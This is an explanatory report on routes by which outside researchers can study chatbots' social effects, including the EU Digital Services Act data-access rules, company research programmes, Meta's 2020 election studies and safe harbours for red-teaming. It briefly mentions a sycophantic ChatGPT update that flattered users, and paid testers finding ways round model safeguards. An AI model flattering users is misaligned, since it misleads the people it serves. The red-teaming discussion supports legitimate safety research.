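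OpenAI might object that the data would expose trade secrets, for example by revealing how its classifiers work or which features it is testing. Under the delegated regulation, commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusal, though they can justify stricter conditions of access. Tech Policy Press doubts that regulators or researchers will have much chance to verify such objections. Regulators can consult independent experts, however, and Article 40(3) lets them demand that a company explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. The regulator could therefore ask OpenAI how it checks for sycophancy before a release, but researchers such as the Dutch team could only request data.

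The team must also connect its subject to systemic risk. Mental well-being is on the Commission's list, and the large number of users helps the team's case. If OpenAI's 0.15% applied to its 185.6 million monthly search users in the EU, about 280,000 people would show heightened attachment. This is only a rough estimate, because the rate comes from weekly users worldwide. A regulator might be less impressed by an effect as small as the 0.10 SD difference in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI. But Article 40(4) covers the "detection" of risks as well as their study, so the team shouldn't have to prove harm before investigating it. Research on political persuasion could rely on the risk to elections.

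### Public data

A separate provision, Article 40(12), covers data that anyone can see on a service's public pages. Researchers do not need vetted status and can work for a non-profit organisation instead of a university. They must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need. The company must give access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

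| | Article 40(4) | Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Internal | Publicly accessible |
| Who can ask | Vetted researchers at research organisations | Also researchers at non-profit bodies |
| Who receives the application | A national regulator | The company |
| Possible use for ChatGPT | Patterns of use over a year | Chatbots that users have built and published |

This is valuable for social media, where posts and their view counts are public. In October 2025, for example, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the effects of algorithms, described a request that several organisations had sent to Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, YouTube and X for a daily overview of the most viral posts in each EU country. But almost everything that matters about ChatGPT's social effects happens in private conversations. The law firm Hogan Lovells also notes that the delegated regulation does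 not cover public data, so the regulation's portal and mediation procedure do not help with requests for it.

### Records without experiments

Even if its request fully succeeded, the Dutch team would learn only what people did. Article 40 gives researchers no right to assign users to warmer or colder versions of a chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did, or to make some of them stop using it. Like donated logs, the records would also not measure how lonely people were. The delegated regulation anticipates that researchers will combine company data with other sources, so the team could survey volunteers monthly and, with their agreement, include their records.

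Researchers may be able to use experiments that OpenAI has already run. The European Commission lists A/B test results among the data that vetted researchers can request. If OpenAI randomly assigned a million people to an old version of ChatGPT and a million to a new one, a comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in heightened attachment from 0.15% of users to 0.166%. The trials described earlier had at most a few thousand participants, too few to detect such a small change in such a rare outcome.

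A company's own A/B tests have limits too. The company chooses what to vary, and the comparison ends once everyone receives the new version, often before slow effects could appear. The company may also have kept only a summary. In April 2025, a summary of OpenAI's A/B test would have given the same misleading result, that users liked the sycophantic update. Outside researchers would have needed the underlying data to look for other effects.

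### How requests have fared so far

The delegated regulation came into force on 29 October 2025, and that week AlgorithmWatch submitted one of the first Article 40(4) requests, about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results. AlgorithmWatch wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read the summary, because it fears that news sites will lose the readers they depend on. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that the organisation was already using vetted access for this investigation. AlgorithmWatch's announcements date from the week of the request, so they are not evidence that Google supplied the data.

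The DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a research project, has monitored since early 2024 whether scientists and non-profit organisations receive data under the law. It produced the policy paper *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission has issued at least one penalty over access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for failing to give researchers this access.

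DSA enforcement is slow compared with the pace of AI releases. According to Verfassungsblog, a typical investigation takes 18 to 24 months. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about seven more models in 18 months, so researchers who had to wait for an investigation could receive data on a model that nobody used any more.

Other AI rules give outside researchers less access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks companies to let independent evaluators test their most capable models. That could help researchers study simulated conversations, but it doesn't give them access to users' records. The main US state laws on advanced AI cover what companies must publish or report about safety, and have no equivalent of Article 40(4).

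## Access that companies grant, and research without it

The DSA applies only in the EU, and it gives researchers access to records but doesn't let them run experiments. Researchers who want to experiment on a company's product, or who work outside the EU, must ask the company for access or do their research without it.

The research support that companies advertise is mostly free use of their models. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises free accounts to 100,000 researchers, and Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted accounts. A psychologist with such an account can see how a chatbot answers a message about loneliness, but not how many people send such messages or whether they feel lonelier a year later. She needs data about users to answer those questions, and companies share that far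 less often.

### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

In June 2026 OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange, which lets selected outsiders analyse data on how people use its products. OpenAI may give a technical screening to whoever will do the analysis. Applicants do not need a university post, but all 19 people in the 14 entries OpenAI lists for the first cohort have academic affiliations.

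In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offers each project a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for a research assistant, a total of $115,000 over a full year. Researchers get usage data under a non-disclosure agreement and must do the analysis themselves. OpenAI rules out sharing conversations "under any circumstances".

OpenAI's terms don't exclude studies of social effects but are poorly suited to them. Most of the ten suggested topics concern jobs, firms and markets. Loneliness, attachment and persuasion are not on the list, though OpenAI says it is not exhaustive. The closest topic is household welfare, which includes caregiving and how people spend their time. A team might combine usage records with a time-use survey to see whether people who rely more on ChatGPT spend less time with relatives. Without access to the conversations, the team would need OpenAI to label them by topic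 to distinguish requests for comfort from requests for recipes.

Researchers keep control of study design and analysis, but they must share interim findings and coordinate publication with OpenAI. The company reviews their work for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The published terms contain no explicit veto, but they set no deadline for the review and don't guarantee that researchers can publish if OpenAI objects. A disagreement about context could go on for months because it is harder to resolve than a privacy problem, which researchers can fix by removing a figure. Each project's contract contains the binding terms and may be clearer.

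Former staff have given some reason to worry about this. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED report in which four unnamed people said that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. One economist, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. These accounts are evidence of the company's incentives, but they concern employees and predate the Exchange, so they don't show how it treats outside researchers.

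OpenAI also publishes some totals that anyone can download. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduces data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can publish whatever they find in these data, but they can't tell from country totals whether a person became more dependent from one month to the next.

### Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic has let outside researchers study something closer to social effects. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. Each team chose its own questions, and the Oxford team asked how people feel while using Claude.

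The researchers wrote questions such as whether the user seemed frustrated. Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per team, and Anthropic's software grouped the answers into categories. The teams received each category's description and size, but not the conversations themselves.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out firmer publication terms than OpenAI's. Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, information that might help people break its usage policies, confidential information and accuracy. The contracts explicitly allow researchers to publish findings that are inconvenient for the company. But Anthropic picked teams it already knew and decided which results they received. It edited or removed 2% to 3% of the open-ended categories, mostly to avoid revealing how users had bypassed its safeguards.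 It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading categories.

Oxford's early results show that people tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm and to push back where it refused or disagreed. Warm replies may improve people's mood, or cheerful people may prompt warmer replies. The same AI also judged both sides of each conversation, so a mistake about one side could affect its judgement of the other. Anthropic warns that the original accuracy tests of its software did not cover judgements about users' emotions.

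The method works poorly for slow or rare effects. Each study uses a fresh random sample of conversations, so researchers can't follow a person over time. The software also leaves out categories with too few users or conversations. If severe attachment occurs in 1 in 1,200 conversations, as in the study by Sharma and colleagues, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 208 cases. Privacy testers at Imperial College London traced one category to a popular open-source project, though they could not identify any users. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum category size substantially, which will make rare harms harder to study.

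The partnerships began in February 2026 and the first results appeared in late August. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run and has not decided how far to expand it.

Outsiders are getting deeper access through arrangements that are not designed for studying users' relationships. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that also includes audits. Microsoft invites outside proposals through its AI Economy Institute, but the latest call concerns companies and work. Google does not appear to have announced a comparable programme for data on Gemini's users.

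### Money without data

Companies also pay for research on social effects without supplying any records. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 entries.

In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) argue that OpenAI's research grants are too small. The awards ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. They expect underfunded studies to give inconclusive results, which a company can cite as a sign of scientific doubt. They also report that bereaved families refuse to talk to scientists who take money from the companies the families blame. They think OpenAI should have offered its records of how people use ChatGPT.

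OpenAI's next programme, announced in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), partly addresses the complaint about money. It provides $5 million in grants of up to $1 million each, with a focus on teenagers' social and emotional development. Grantees must send OpenAI a final report, and the company encourages them to publish but doesn't require it. The announcement still offers no usage data. A team could pay for a year-long trial with its own participants, but it could check their self-reported ChatGPT use only if they donated their chat histories.

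Company-funded research can produce results that are unfavorable to the company. OpenAI helped pay for the trial in which people became less lonely after giving up AI. But OpenAI chooses which proposals to fund, and outsiders can't see which ones it rejected.

### Independence by permission: Meta in 2020

The closest precedent for a large study inside a company's product is the set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. The deactivation study by Allcott and colleagues was one of them. Facebook, now Meta, approached two academics, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who chose 15 more.

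The academics took no payment from Meta, which covered the costs of the research. They designed the studies with Meta's researchers, and the plans were registered in advance. Meta's staff handled the raw data and changed the feeds of people who had agreed to take part. The lead academics had final say over the content of the papers. Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds, but it could not block a result just because it disliked the finding.

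The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues replaced the usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, people spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but said it should not be a model for future work with companies. The academics were independent because Meta allowed them to be. They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed, so they could have missed a useful measure they had never heard of.

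A dispute in 2024 showed how much the company's other decisions can affect an experiment. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta's emergency measures to limit misinformation around the election had overlapped with the experiment, and found that the share of news from untrustworthy sources in Facebook users' feeds fell during this period. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the newest-first feed with a ranked feed that contained less news from untrustworthy sources than usual.

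Suppose untrustworthy sources normally make up 6% of the news in the ranked feed, emergency measures cut this to 3%, and the newest-first feed has 5%. An experiment during the emergency would find that ranking reduces exposure to untrustworthy sources, although ranking normally increases that exposure.

Guess and colleagues replied that their comparison was still valid for the period they studied, because participants were randomly assigned to feeds, and that they had warned in the paper against assuming the same results at other times. They also questioned whether the critics' data could show that the emergency measures had caused the fall. Meta said that it had made the measures public at the time. Both replies have merit, but neither makes the results a good guide to Facebook's feed in an ordinary month. A trial of ChatGPT could have the same problem. If OpenAI made the model less sycophantic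 in the second week, researchers would need to know when the change happened and which participants received it.

### What researchers can do without permission

Researchers can study a product that anyone can use, as the MIRROR-Eval team and Guingrich and Graziano did with Replika, or build their own chatbot on a paid model, as Velez and colleagues did. But a company may withdraw the model during a study, unless its weights are open.

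Terms of service also restrict this work. OpenAI's terms forbid users to extract data from its services automatically, bypass its safety measures or use its outputs to build competing models. A researcher who wrote a script to send thousands of messages through the consumer app could lose her account, even if she was testing whether the app's safeguards work. Paid programming interfaces allow automation, but researchers can't use them to test the app itself. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits for its models, but they must still follow its usual policies.

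Companies sometimes enforce such rules against academics. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had collected political advertisements through a browser extension that volunteers installed. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. The researchers replied that the volunteers had agreed to take part and that the company was silencing its critics. Researchers who collected chatbot conversations this way would run a similar risk, which is one reason to use the official export function instead.

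### Legal protection for good-faith testing

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from being sued if they followed agreed rules, such as respecting users' privacy and reporting dangerous flaws before publishing them. A technical safe harbour would protect them from having their accounts suspended, which can end a study even without a lawsuit. Independent reviewers would decide who qualifies for this second protection or hear appeals.

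The idea comes from computer security, where many companies promise not to sue people who find and report weaknesses. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding standard reports for flaws in AI systems, company programmes to receive them, and a centre to pass them on to other developers whose systems might have the same flaw.

One objection is that malicious users could claim to be researchers. Agreed rules reduce this risk because they would not protect someone who publishes a working method for getting bomb-making instructions. A company also can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker while messages are arriving. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest registering researchers in advance, but researchers would then again need a form of permission from the company unless someone else approved them.

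Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid testers to find ways round particular safeguards, especially those against biological weapons. HackerOne, which runs such schemes for many firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in early 2026, but it protects researchers only at companies that adopt it. These schemes suit failures that a tester can demonstrate on demand, unlike a fall in users' satisfaction with their friends over three weeks.

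In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on bias and other harmful AI outputs from the ban on breaking digital locks, largely because the obstacles to that research came from companies' control over their own services rather than from the ban. A safe harbour would protect only testing, and would not oblige a company to hand over records or run an experiment on its users.

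### Public institutes

A government body can pay for trials that most universities can't afford, without taking money from the company whose product it studies. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2025 it reported an annual budget of about £66 million. Its researchers helped run the four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI and the political persuasion experiments with nearly 77,000 people.

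The institute has no legal power to demand a company's models or data. Companies have let it test some models before release under voluntary agreements, so for that work it needs their permission, much as a university does.

The UK AI Security Institute's agenda depends on the government. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would focus on security, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its research on emotional reliance, but a later government could end that research. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements and prioritizes national security.

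### Who controls each kind of study

| Route | Who chooses the question | Who can randomise | Who sees raw conversations | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Exchange | Researchers propose, OpenAI selects | OpenAI, within ChatGPT | No outsider | Unclear; OpenAI reviews the work |
| Anthropic's pilot | Researchers at invited institutions | Nobody; the studies were observational | No outsider | Anthropic, on limited grounds |
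| Joint authorship, as with OpenAI and MIT | Company and academics | Company and academics together | Depends on consent and the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| Researchers' own chatbot | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | No AI company |
| Request under the DSA | Researchers, if a regulator approves | Nobody | Vetted researchers, if the regulator allows it | No company veto |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, within government priorities | The institute, in its own trials | The institute, in its own trials | The government; companies where agreements allow |

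Meta's 2020 project would be closest to joint authorship, though it used feeds and browsing records rather than conversations. It let academics help design experiments inside a product people already used, which neither the DSA nor a self-built chatbot allows. However, the project could not begin without Meta's agreement.

Researchers can overcome some of these limits by combining methods. Zhao and colleagues, for example, paid people to give up AI and also asked for their ChatGPT records. But they could not have given half of those people a less flattering version of ChatGPT, because only OpenAI can change the product.
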